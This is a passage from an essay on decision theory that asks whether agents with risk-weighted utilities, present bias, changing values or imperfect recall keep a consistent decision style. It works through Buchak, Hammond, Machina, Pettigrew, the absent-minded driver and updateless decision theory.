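If we add the date to the gardener's state, she has state-by-state consistency after all. A single function can favour planting on day 25 and selling on day 26. This seems right if her lease ends on day 30, because the time left on it affects what she can earn, just as the cards affect what a card player can win. It is less obviously right if she could keep the garden but doesn't care about anything after day 30, because the date then marks a change in what she cares about.

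If we include it, no state ever occurs twice, so one function can fit any behaviour, as it could when we counted the hand number for the erratic card player. An observer could also never catch the agent choosing differently in the same state. We can reduce this problem by adding to the state only what we need to explain the agent's choices. The gardener's state needs to record only whether at least five days remain.

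Adding the date to its state does not stop the present-biased agent from reversing its plan. On day 0 it still prefers the 120, and on day 30 it still takes the 100. *Here, there and everywhere* (Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo, 2026) explains why. In its mathematical model, a plan's value depends on both the future states it leads to and the state from which the agent evaluates it. When the agent evaluates the plan again later, it does so from a new state. The paper treats non-exponential discounting as a special case in which this state includes a clock. The clock turns dependence on time into dependence on the state, but that state still changes, so the agent's plans can change too.

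Lin's anchored function has the same structure, so an agent's plans can be unstable even if it doesn't discount the future. At the start, the best plan for the shopper who trades fruit is to trade for the basket with two pears and stop, but once she has it, she prefers the one with two plums. She drops her plan right after its first step, even if both trades take place within a minute.

We could prevent these reversals by requiring an agent to rank final results the same way from every standpoint. For dated rewards, though, this requirement is just time consistency. Under it, the present-biased agent would not count as having a style, even though that agent meets Lin's formal definition.

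## Stable attitudes to risk in decision trees

The present-biased agent drops its plan because a reward has come closer. An agent that doesn't discount future rewards can also drop its plans if it is cautious in a certain way. Caution is probably the most common example of a decision style, so it is a good test of what a consistent style requires.

The cautious card player's caution came entirely from her utilities, which made losing 60 chips matter more to her than winning 60. Expected utility theory usually explains caution this way, but some philosophers and economists think this explanation leaves out a second kind of caution.

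### Caution as a way of pursuing one's ends

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma (2019) says that both answers seem sensible. A hundred bets bring in $5,000 on average and lose money less than 0.5% of the time. But Samuelson proved that if an expected utility maximiser would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series, he must also refuse the series.

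If the man refuses the bet, a dollar gained is worth to him, on average, at most half as much as a dollar lost. If he would also refuse it when he was $200 richer, the next few hundred dollars must each be worth, on average, at most half as much as the dollars before them, and the same holds for each further $200 at which he would refuse. By Thoma's calculation, once he is $2,000 richer an extra dollar is worth at most 0.2% of what it is worth at the bottom of the range, so his mild caution about small bets implies absurd caution about large ones.

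In the book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak adds a third ingredient to utilities and probabilities. It is a risk function, r, which turns the probability of doing better into a weight between 0 and 1. Put the possible results of a gamble in order from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The gamble's risk-weighted expected utility is:

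REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

The agent starts with the worst result, which is the least it can get, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of getting that improvement. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with an even chance gets a weight of only a quarter, so the agent is cautious even if every dollar is worth the same to it.

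With r(p) = p² and a utility of 1 per dollar, Samuelson's colleague comes out as he described himself:

| Number of bets taken together | Risk-weighted value | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25 | 50 |
| 2 | −12.50 | 100 |
| 3 | 9.38 | 150 |
| 100 | 4,004.56 | 5,000 |

On Buchak's interpretation, utilities represent an agent's goals, and r represents how it goes about achieving them. Two people might want the same things equally strongly and agree about all the probabilities, yet differ in that one is prudent and the other venturesome. *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking* describes this as caring about a gamble's global features, such as its minimum, maximum and spread, as well as about each result separately. Buchak treats r as a fairly stable character trait, and the distinction between r and utilities is very close to Lin's distinction between style and goals.

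But the expected-value version of Lin's rule can't accommodate Buchak's agents, because it always multiplies scores by plain probabilities. The simpler version can, for the same reason that it allowed a strict preference for tossing a coin.

### A plan that reverses after a coin toss

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the agent gets 1. On tails, it chooses between a sure 1 and an even chance of 6 or 0. These numbers are utilities, and the agent's risk function is r(p) = p².

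Before the toss, the agent can plan to take the sure 1 or to gamble. The safe plan gives 1 whatever happens. The risky plan gives 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 6 with probability 1/4, so the chance of getting at least 1 is 3/4.

| | Sure 1 after tails | Gamble after tails |
|---|---|---|
| REU before the toss | **1** | (3/4)² × 1 + (1/4)² × 5 = 0.875 |
| REU after tails | 1 | (1/2)² × 6 = **1.5** |
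| Expected utility before the toss | 1 | 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 6 = **2** |
| Expected utility after tails | 1 | 1/2 × 6 = **3** |

The agent prefers the safe plan in advance and the gamble once the coin has come down tails. Its utilities and risk function haven't changed, and it has learned nothing about its chances in the gamble. An expected utility maximiser prefers the gamble both times. Its preference would stay the same whatever its utilities were, because the heads branch adds the same amount to the expected utility of both plans. The cautious card player could therefore never reverse a plan in this way, however cautious she was.

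Not all of Buchak's agents reverse their plans in this tree either. With a milder risk function, r(p) = p^1.5, the gamble is worth more than the sure 1 both before the toss (1.27) and after tails (2.12). With a more cautious one, r(p) = p³, it is worth less both times (0.5 and 0.75). The reversal happens for exponents between about 1.8 and 2.6. An agent at the cautious extreme compares gambles only by their worst results, and would take the sure 1 both times. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) incorporates this rule by allowing infinite weights. But for every exponent other than 1, the agent changes its mind in some other tree.

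### Three ways of going through the tree

A risk function describes how an agent ranks gambles, but not what the agent does when its rankings at two points in a decision tree disagree. Decision theorists usually distinguish three types of agent, which differ in how they respond to such a disagreement.

A naive agent plans to take the sure 1. If the coin lands on tails, the agent reconsiders the two options and gambles. It would not have paid beforehand to remove the gamble, because it didn't expect to choose it.

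A sophisticated agent works backwards. It foresees that it will gamble after tails, so the safe plan isn't available and the tree is worth only 0.875 to it. Before the toss, it would pay up to 0.125 to have the gamble removed, which would leave it with 1 for certain. The same offer could take the form of a chance to choose before seeing the coin, so the agent would pay to avoid free information.

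If the agent pays 0.1, it ends up with 0.9 whatever happens, when it could have been sure of 1 by keeping its money and taking the sure 1 after tails. Thoma gives the same warning about Samuelson's colleague, who would pay up to $4,004.56 to bind himself to accept a hundred bets that he was free to accept anyway. The philosopher R. A. Briggs argues that such a payment is irrational. Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that risk-weighted maximisers are still rational.

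A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out. It takes the sure 1 after tails and pays nothing. The drawback is that its choice after tails depends on what would have happened on heads. The next table changes only the heads prize:

| Heads would have paid | Safe plan | Risky plan | What the resolute agent does after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | **0.375** | Gambles |
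| 1 | **1** | 0.875 | Takes the sure 1 |
| 6 | 2.25 | **3.375** | Gambles |

The agent takes the sure 1 only if heads would have paid between 0.5 and 1.5. In that range, the safe plan makes the result of the whole tree certain or nearly certain, which a cautious agent values. Once the coin has landed on tails, though, the heads prize is out of reach, and the two remaining options are the same in every row.

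### Which of the three has the consistent style

All three agents have the same r. The naive and sophisticated agents are straightforwardly consistent state by state, because each applies r to whatever lies ahead and takes the option with the highest score. They differ only in how well they predict their own choices. Both gamble after tails in the tree as it stands, so we can distinguish them only by offering to remove that choice.

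The resolute agent meets Lin's condition only if its state after tails includes the heads prize. If the state contains just the two remaining options, no single function can rank the gamble strictly above the sure 1 in the first row of the table and strictly below it in the second. Adding the heads prize is less arbitrary than numbering the hands of an erratic card player, because the heads prize affects how this agent ranks its plans, which was Haskell's test for what to remember.

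If consistency means keeping to the plan one judged best, only the resolute agent is consistent. It is also the only agent whose behaviour looks cautious in the ordinary sense without outside help. The naive agent has the same attitude to risk but ends up with a 50% chance of getting nothing.

Three agents with the same goals, beliefs and risk function r follow different policies, and the differences are systematic enough to predict. So a full description of an agent's style of dealing with risk has to include more than r. It also has to include the point from which the agent evaluates its options and what it does about its earlier evaluations.

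### The conditions that together give independence

The coin tree is an example of a general conflict. Recall that under the independence axiom, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change their ranking. Three conditions on choice in decision trees are enough to derive it:

- **Equivalence of plan and tree.** The agent ranks the plans in a tree as it would rank the same probabilities of the same results in a single choice.
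- **Dynamic consistency.** The plan it judges best in advance is still the one it judges best at each later point that the plan leads to.
- **Separability.** Its ranking of the options at any point depends only on what can still happen from there.

Let L, M and N be gambles. Suppose the agent has a probability α of reaching a choice between L and M, and otherwise gets N. Then:

1. By equivalence, it prefers the plan of taking L to the plan of taking M if and only if it prefers αL + (1 − α)N to αM + (1 − α)N.
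2. By dynamic consistency, it prefers the plan of taking L if and only if it still prefers L when it reaches the choice.
3. By separability, it prefers L when it reaches the choice if and only if it prefers L to M when nothing else is involved.

Putting these together, it prefers αL + (1 − α)N to αM + (1 − α)N if and only if it prefers L to M, which is independence. In the coin tree, L is the gamble, M is a sure 1, N is also a sure 1 and α is 1/2. Anyone who violates independence has to give up at least one of the three conditions:

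| Agent | Equivalence of plan and tree | Dynamic consistency | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility maximiser | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Naive | Keeps | **Gives up** | Keeps |
| Sophisticated | **Gives up** | Keeps, among plans it would carry out | Keeps |
| Resolute | Keeps | Keeps | **Gives up** |

The sophisticated agent's entry under dynamic consistency needs the qualification because the safe plan, which the agent would like best if it could rely on itself to follow through, looks worse after tails. The agent doesn't count that plan as an option. Schwarz offers some support for this in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, while discussing trees in which no news arrives between choices. Schwarz asks why an agent's attitude to a plan should stay the same while it carries the plan out, if carrying it out would be irrational.

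The economist Peter Hammond keeps all the conditions. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, presents a Hammond-approved summary of his 1988 paper of the same name. The paper is about rules that give at least one acceptable option at every choice point of every finite decision tree. Hammond assumes that if the same consequences are achievable in two trees, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both. He also assumes that the rule recommends the same options in the remaining part of a tree as it would if that part were the whole problem. These assumptions hold if and only if the agent's choices fit complete, transitive rankings that satisfy independence and a related principle for uncertain events. If small changes in the odds also never make an acceptable option abruptly unacceptable, the agent maximises expected utility.

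Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, frames the argument in terms of mistakes an agent could have foreseen. He borrows an example from Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio because another $93.85 seems trifling next to the car's price. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Savage used the example to explain why he had changed his mind about some of his own choices that violated independence.

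An agent in the coin tree is in a similar position. Taking the sure 1 after tails is a mistake by its ranking at that moment, and gambling is a mistake by its ranking before the toss. But the agent is bound to make a mistake only if the two rankings are about the same thing. They are for Savage's buyer, who gets the same radio at the same price either way. An agent that cares about global features may say that it was judging a whole gamble before the toss and is judging part of one now.

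Mark Machina, another economist, made this reply in 1989. He keeps dynamic consistency and gives up separability, arguing that separability is a hidden assumption that people who violate independence have no reason to accept. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children. Like the man with the spare concert ticket, she would rather toss a coin than pick one of them. If she treated the situation after the toss as a new problem, she would want to toss again, and she would never hand over the treat. A sensible mother tells the losing child that he has already had his chance, which still matters to her even though he lost.

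(The vocabulary can cause confusion here. Machina calls separability "consequentialism", while Hammond uses the same word for the condition that the shape of the tree doesn't matter.)

Edward McClennen, the philosopher who developed the theory of resolute choice in a 1990 book, also gives up separability. A resolute agent may prefer the gamble after tails but stick to its plan anyway, or, like Machina's mother, it may still rank the options as parts of the original gamble and so prefer the sure 1. Only the second agent follows Lin's rule, since the first takes an action it currently ranks lower. Critics of resolute choice usually have the first agent in mind. Thoma defends that agent by arguing that if its utilities alone represent its goals, it can act against a later ranking of gambles without defeating those goals.

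Giving up separability has a bigger drawback than the coin tree suggests. If an unrealised heads prize can affect a choice, so can every other risk the agent has ever run, and two people facing identical options might rightly choose differently because of gambles they took in their twenties. The mother can answer this objection, because only her own toss was about who should get the treat, but Buchak's formula doesn't limit which past risks count.

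An agent that gives up equivalence instead cares about when uncertainty is resolved, as the sophisticated agent does when it pays for the chance to choose before seeing the coin. Economists who model saving have a related problem. According to *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026), standard models that separate a person's attitude to risk from her patience can't generally combine time consistency with indifference to when risk is resolved.

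### Choosing in advance how to choose

The philosopher Brian Weatherson offers a different criticism. He defends the principle that, in a tree with only one real choice, if it is rational to decide in advance to do X at that choice, then it must be rational to do X when one gets there. He argues that under this principle Buchak's risk function has to be r(p) = p.

Two families of trees show why. Suppose an agent has probability q of reaching a choice between a sure 1 and a chance p of winning z. It gets 0 in every other case. Suppose also that z makes the agent indifferent when it reaches the choice, so r(p)z = 1. If its plans match its later choices, it must also be indifferent in advance.

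- **If it gets 0 when it doesn't reach the choice**, the safe plan scores r(q) and the risky plan scores r(qp)z. These are equal only if r(qp) = r(q)r(p). For this to hold for all p and q, r must be a power, r(p) = pᵏ.
- **If it gets 1 when it doesn't reach the choice**, the safe plan scores 1 and the risky plan scores r(1 − q + qp) + r(qp)(z − 1). As p shrinks towards 0, the second score approaches r(1 − q) + r(q), which must therefore equal 1. With q = 1/2, this gives 2 × (1/2)ᵏ = 1, so k = 1.

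The risk function p² passes the first test and fails the second. This is why the agent in the coin tree would stick to its plan if heads paid 0 but not if heads paid 1. Weatherson accepts that someone who breaks the principle needn't suffer a sure loss, but still regards breaking it as inconsistent. Machina's mother would deny the inconsistency, because she takes "what should I do if the coin lands on tails?" to be a question about the whole toss.

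Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, ask whether someone who follows a decision theory would, by that theory, choose to follow it. They begin with a famous set of choices described by Maurice Allais in 1953, in which the prize depends on which of 100 lottery tickets comes up:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
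| 1B | £0 | £5m | £1m |
| 2A | £1m | £1m | £0 |
| 2B | £0 | £5m | £0 |

Many people prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. No expected utility maximiser can have both preferences, because the options in each pair differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and on those tickets the two pairs are identical. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* describes three possible responses, which are to call these preferences irrational, to redescribe the results so that the preferences fit expected utility, or to reject expected utility. Buchak rejects it. Suppose £5m is worth 1.5 times as much as £1m to someone whose risk function is p². Then 1A scores 1 and 1B scores 0.985, while 2A scores 0.012 and 2B scores 0.015, so this person prefers 1A and 2B, which is Allais's pattern.

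Suppose this person has an 11% chance of having to choose between two stocks, and will otherwise receive £1m. The safe stock pays £1m. The risky one pays £5m with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. If she faces the choice, the risky stock scores (10/11)² × 1.5 = 1.24, so she picks it. But if she has to leave instructions for her broker beforehand, her options are exactly 1A and 1B, and she tells the broker to pick the safe stock, which she prefers at that point to leaving the choice to herself later.

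Pettigrew and colleagues call a decision theory self-undermining when it has this result, and argue that no such theory can be correct. They show that any violation of independence produces such a case. Expected utility theory doesn't have the problem, at least when the agent's choices don't influence the state of the world.

Pettigrew and colleagues found the same problem in a range of cases more natural than this example, which a defender of Buchak might call contrived because few people expect an 11% chance of one particular choice and £1m otherwise. In these cases, an agent with a power risk function will choose between two unknown options, with utilities drawn at random from common distributions. They admit that they have no general result, but for every exponent they tried from 0.5 to 2, except 1, the agent preferred a different strategy to its own. It could even find a better strategy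 by using the same theory with a different exponent, so it was dissatisfied with its own degree of caution even though its goals hadn't changed.

Another defence is that the agent should change its probabilities when it learns which choice it faces. In the coin tree, the gamble scores less than 1 only if the agent's probability of winning is below about 0.41, so the agent would have to lower it from 0.5 just because a separate coin landed on tails. Pettigrew and colleagues reasonably call this "a significant bullet to bite".

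Their argument is weaker against a resolute agent. If the woman with the broker carries out the plan she would have chosen in advance, she picks the safe stock herself, and her instructions match what she does. The argument works against people who violate independence and also decide afresh at each point. As with Hammond's theorem, its force depends largely on whether separability is a reasonable demand.

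### How much caution survives a lifetime of gambles

Thoma raises a problem for resolute agents in particular. Samuelson's colleague refuses one bet but accepts a series of a hundred. In practice, nobody faces just one risky choice. Most people face thousands of small gambles, such as taking a train that may be late or trying a restaurant that may be bad. A resolute agent that plans for all of them together should evaluate them as a series.

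As the number of repetitions grows, the risk-weighted value per gamble approaches the gamble's ordinary expected utility, so the agent's risk function eventually makes very little difference to how she evaluates the small gambles. Thoma imagines a commuter whose choice between cycling and an unreliable train has the same utilities as Samuelson's bet. She cycles both times if she plans two journeys at a time, but takes the train every time if she plans three. Adding an unrelated choice of restaurant can have the same effect.

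The best plan changes even sooner in the coin tree. For a single round, taking the sure 1 is best for the agent with r(p) = p². But if the agent expects to go through the tree twice and plans for both rounds together, gambling after every tails scores 2.23 and taking the sure 1 every time scores 2.

Thoma assumes that rational agents should try to decide as they would if they considered everything relevant, including all their later choices. A resolute agent that does this will treat small gambles almost as an expected utility maximiser would, so its supposed prudence will hardly ever show in its choices. Much the same is true of a sophisticated agent that never knows which gamble will be its last, provided it always thinks many more are likely.

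We could instead let agents consider as few or as many choices together as they like, or let them be resolute only some of the time. Then an agent with a very cautious r can accept every bet by considering them together, and one with a bolder r can refuse them all by considering them separately. Thoma concludes that r then no longer represents a stable disposition, unless the agent also has a stable habit of considering a certain number of choices together.

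This seems right for lunches and train journeys, but less so for large risks. Many small, independent gambles add up to something close to a fixed sum, and adding a fixed sum to a gamble doesn't change how r affects it. Someone deciding whether to stake her house on a business therefore can't rely on small everyday gambles to average out the risk, and her risk function should matter almost as much as if this were her only gamble. The same applies to gambles that tend to go wrong together, such as a job and savings that both depend on one company. Thoma's argument is explicitly about small stakes and reasonably independent gambles.

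In everyday choices, then, Samuelson's colleague is cautious as much because he considers bets one at a time as because of his risk function. A man with the same goals, beliefs and risk function who considered a year's bets together would accept nearly all of them, and their friends would probably describe the two men as opposites.

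## Learning, forgetting and approving of past choices

The present-biased agent and the cautious gamblers dropped their plans without changing their preferences or forgetting anything. Real people also learn, forget and come to want different things, so they can keep a style for long only if it can last through some of these changes. Under Lin's endorsement condition, an agent keeps its style through such changes if, knowing what it knows now, it still approves of its past choices.

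Lin adds that only the agent can know whether it meets this condition, and that an agent often suffers psychologically when it rejects its earlier beliefs or preferences. Lin says this is why young people change more easily than old people, who have more entrenched decisions to overturn.

### A chess player whose favourite opening loses

The aggressive card player disowned a single raise when he learned what his opponent's medium bets meant. An agent can disown a whole career of choices in the same way. Suppose a chess player has used the same gambit for ten years. She scores a win as 1 and any other result as 0, and adds 0.2 if she gets to attack. She believes the gambit wins half her games and a quieter opening would win 60%, so the gambit scores 0.7 and the quiet opening 0.6. Then she checks her records and finds that the gambit has won only 30% of the time, which lowers its score to 0.5,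 below that of the quiet opening.

Given what she knows now, she disapproves of ten years of her own opening moves, so by Lin's wording she has lost her style. But she wants exactly what she wanted before. If she finds another attacking opening that wins half her games, she will take it up for the same reason she took up the gambit.

We can repair the criterion by having her judge each past choice by the information she had then and the preferences she has now. She approves of a past action *a* if, for every alternative *a′* that she had:

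E[u_now(a) | what she knew then] ≥ E[u_now(a′) | what she knew then]

By this test, which combines her old information with her present utilities, she approves of the gambit. If the test used her old utilities too, it would only show whether she followed her own rule at the time, and she could pass it however much her preferences had changed since.

The repaired version also separates bad luck from carelessness. If she never looked at her records because she was lazy, she can approve of playing the gambit, given what she believed, and still disapprove of not checking. She may also find it painful to have wasted ten years, even though her preferences are the same, so the psychological distress that Lin describes isn't a reliable sign that someone's style has changed.

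### When values change

Some changes in what people want come from changes in what they believe. A man who avoids a restaurant after hearing that it poisoned someone still wants a good meal that won't make him ill. Philosophers call a change of preference fundamental when new information doesn't explain it.

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who will one day inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, whatever he says later. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives a modern version. Fernando can make a binding choice to have his pension scheme give 10% of his payments to charity after he retires, but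 he expects that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children.

The older nobleman disapproves of having signed. He would disapprove whether he used his present knowledge or what he knew as a young man, because the change is in how much he cares about the peasants. Both versions of the criterion therefore correctly imply that his decision style has changed.

However, the nobleman probably still approves of his marriage and most of his other decisions. Lin doesn't specify how many past decisions an agent can stop approving of before it counts as having a new style. If one were enough, hardly anyone would keep a style for a year. It seems better to apply the criterion to one kind of decision at a time and conclude that the nobleman has changed his style with property but not, say, with friends.

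A woman might drink heavily for years, reach a crisis, convert to a strict religion and be grateful for everything that led her there, including the drinking. Judging by what she knows now, she endorses her past decisions, so Lin's wording implies that she has kept her style, even though almost all her preferences have changed. The repaired version does better because it judges the drinking by what she knew at the time. She had no idea then that it would lead to her conversion, so by her present values it was a bad choice.

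The repair doesn't help when a person can foresee that she will approve. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She would now much rather wait. But if she doesn't, she will probably love the resulting child so much that she will prefer having had that child to any other. She knows all this in advance, so whichever information she uses, a bond that the decision itself created will later lead her to approve of not waiting.

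| Person | Have the relevant preferences changed? | Approves, given present knowledge? | Approves, given what the person knew then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess player | No | No | Yes |
| Nobleman | Yes | No | No |
| Convert | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deborah, if she doesn't wait | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Approval can also be impossible to get. In an example from Pettigrew, Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel that would meet her present literary standards. If she writes it, doing so will raise her standards, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same, and she will wish she had. An agent that tried to keep its style by choosing only what it would later endorse would have no acceptable option here.

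### A chain of small changes

Giang, also from Pettigrew's book, values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more. He expects this to happen if he spends more time with his friend Gail. Suppose he does, and each change in his values leaves him wanting to value frivolity slightly more.

Suppose a man chooses once a year between a lecture and a comedy show. The lecture's score is the weight he puts on seriousness, and the comedy show's score is 1 minus that weight. The weight starts at 0.85 and falls by 0.1 a year. People rarely disapprove of a past choice over a small difference, so we can assume he approves of one if it scores at most 0.2 less than the alternative by his present values.

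| Year | Lecture | Comedy | Approves of last year's choice? | Approves of his choice in year 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.85** | 0.15 | | |
| 4 | **0.55** | 0.45 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.45 | **0.55** | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.35 | **0.65** | Yes | No |
| 8 | 0.15 | **0.85** | Yes | No |

If Giang's style lasts as long as he approves of the previous year's choices, he has the same style throughout, although he always prefers lectures at the start and comedy at the end. If he has to approve of every past choice, his style ends in year 6, even though his values change no more that year than in any other. Judging his past choices by the information he had at the time makes no difference, since he hasn't learned anything relevant.

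I think it is clearer to say that Giang's style changed gradually and that he approved of each step. If we counted the long chain as one style, as we might call Latin and Italian stages of one language, we would learn little about what someone wants now from knowing that he had kept his style for eight years.

People also can't always choose between possible changes by asking whether they will later approve of their choice. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri can take a job as a conservation officer, which suits her present values, or train for the police, which would probably make her value conformity more and so come to suit her. She will approve of her decision either way. Pettigrew proposes that she choose by a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves.

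For example, suppose the conservation job is worth 6 by her present values and would leave them unchanged. Police work is worth 3 by her present values and 6.5 by the values it would give her. If she puts a weight of *w* on her future values and 1 − *w* on her present ones, police work scores 3 + 3.5*w*, so she should choose it only if *w* is above about 0.86. This assumes that we can compare the utilities of different selves, a problem Pettigrew devotes a chapter to. Under Lin's criterion, by contrast, the latest self always decides.

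### A driver who cannot tell where he is

A person can judge a past choice by what she knew at the time only if she remembers what she knew. Forgetting can also make her choice conflict with her plan, even when her preferences never change.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The road has two junctions. If he exits at the first, he ends up in a disastrous area (payoff 0). If he exits at the second, he gets home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The junctions look alike, and he knows that he won't remember at either one whether he has already passed the other.

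He can't plan to continue at the first and exit at the second. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. But he can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability *p* at each junction, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is therefore worth:

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The plan is worth the most, 4/3, at p = 2/3, where the slope of this curve, 4 − 6p, is zero. So he strictly prefers to randomise, which the expected-value version of Lin's rule never allows. Piccione and Rubinstein credit J. R. Isbell with showing in 1957 that randomising can help in this way only if the agent can't tell apart two points on the same path.

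Now he reaches a junction. In three typical trips he reaches the first junction three times and the second twice, so he should think that he is at the first with probability 3/5. Call this probability α. If he could choose a new *p* for this junction and any later one, its value would be:

W(p) = α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)[p + 4(1 − p)]

Setting the slope to zero gives 7α − 3 − 6αp = 0, so p = (7α − 3)/(6α). With α = 0.6, this is 1/3. By this calculation, switching to 1/3 gives an expected payoff of 1.8, and keeping to 2/3 gives 1.6, so he should change his plan. Yet a driver who used 1/3 from the start would average only 1. Piccione and Rubinstein stress that he has the same preferences as in the bar and has learned nothing, because he already knew he would reach a junction.

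The figure of 1.6 is itself odd, because the plan was worth only 4/3 in the bar. Of three typical trips, one ends at the first exit and is worth 0, and the other two are worth 2 each on average, so the average per trip is 4/3. At a junction, the driver in effect counts the two better trips twice, because each passes two junctions. The average over the five junction visits is therefore (2 × 2 × 2 + 0)/5 = 1.6.

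Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They argue that the driver can decide only what to do at his current junction, so he should treat his behaviour at the other junction as fixed. Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 there. If he is now at the first junction and continues, his expected payoff is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2.

| Choice now | If this is the first junction (probability 0.6) | If this is the second (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
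|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |

The two actions are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann and colleagues state more generally that the best choice at the planning stage is also the best at the moment of action. Lin's rule also permits the plan, because an agent may take either of two actions that tie. But the tie gives him no reason to continue with probability 2/3 in particular, so he has to remember that number or work it out again.

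Their solution also depends on his being able to randomise. If he can't, he plans always to continue. When he reaches a junction, he is then equally likely to be at either one, so exiting is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If he had planned always to exit, he would know that he was at the first junction, where continuing is better. He would therefore want to depart from either plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein replied to this and other criticisms in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). They accept that a driver may control only his present action, but see no compelling reason to assume it. They argue that if an argument persuades him to exit now, it should persuade him again at the next junction, since he will be in the same position. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would make him treat a change of mind as a single event.

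They also describe a different approach, from the economist Barton Lipman, in which the driver assumes that whatever rule he chooses now will apply at later junctions too. The only rule he would then never want to change is to continue with probability 4/9. This comes from putting α = 1/(1 + p) into the formula for the best *p*, which gives p = 2/3 − p/2. But the rule's expected payoff from the start is only about 1.19, less than the 4/3 he could have had, so he would not choose it in the bar.

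Milano and Perea propose letting the driver reason about how absent-minded he is. A lapse makes him drive past an exit without noticing it, and he may have one at the first exit, the second, both or neither. When he notices an exit, he learns only that he isn't having a lapse at both. In that case either option would have taken him to the motel, so ruling it out doesn't change which option is better. This removes the conflict, but it changes the story, since Piccione and Rubinstein's driver notices every exit without knowing which one it is.

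### Paying for something that did not happen

Learning can also create a conflict, even for someone with fixed preferences and a perfect memory. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines Omega, a completely honest being that can predict what people would do. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You first hear of this when Omega tells you the coin came up tails and asks for the money.

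| Policy | Value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the coin lands on tails | 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = **$4,950** | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | **$0** |

Anyone who knew about the offer in advance would want to be someone who pays. But once the coin has landed tails, paying brings no benefit, and you will never meet Omega again.

In ordinary decision trees, an expected utility maximiser never has this problem. The heads branch of the coin tree added the same amount to both plans, so it could not affect their ranking. Here, what you get on heads depends on Omega's prediction of what you would do on tails.

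LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on a discussion site, treats this as a failure of the two leading decision theories. Causal decision theorists evaluate an action by what it would cause, and evidential decision theorists by what it would be evidence for. In the usual setup, both refuse to pay after tails, though both would have agreed to pay if they could have committed early enough. A causal decision theorist would have to commit before Omega examines her to make its prediction. After that, her choice can no longer affect the prediction, so she refuses to commit even before the toss.

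Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory on the same site, proposed an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An updateless agent chooses a policy by the beliefs it had before it observed anything, and then does whatever the policy requires in the situation it is in. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the procedure:

1. List every possible mapping from observations to actions.
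2. Calculate the expected utility of each mapping without using any observations.
3. Choose the mapping with the highest expected utility.
4. When an observation arrives, take the action that this mapping gives for it.

An updateless agent still responds to what it sees, since its policy can give different actions for different observations. But it doesn't use those observations to change the weight it gives each possible situation. It pays Omega because it still gives heads a weight of one half after the coin has landed on tails. Unlike a resolute agent, which sticks to a plan it has made, an updateless agent acts on the plan it would have made if it had thought of it in time.

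The agent needs to choose its whole policy at once. In Dai's original version, the agent chose each action separately, using its original beliefs. This approach fails in an example from LessWrong, where someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if its choice differs from the one it would have made had the coin landed the other way. If it starts out expecting to take $10 in the other case, it may take $10 in this one too. An agent that compares complete policies sees that "take $20 either way" is best.

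Dai later applied the idea to the absent-minded driver problem in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009). An updateless driver continues with probability 2/3, as he planned in the bar, and never needs to work out which junction he is probably at. Dai admits in the comments on the post that this makes the solution less satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

### The case against paying

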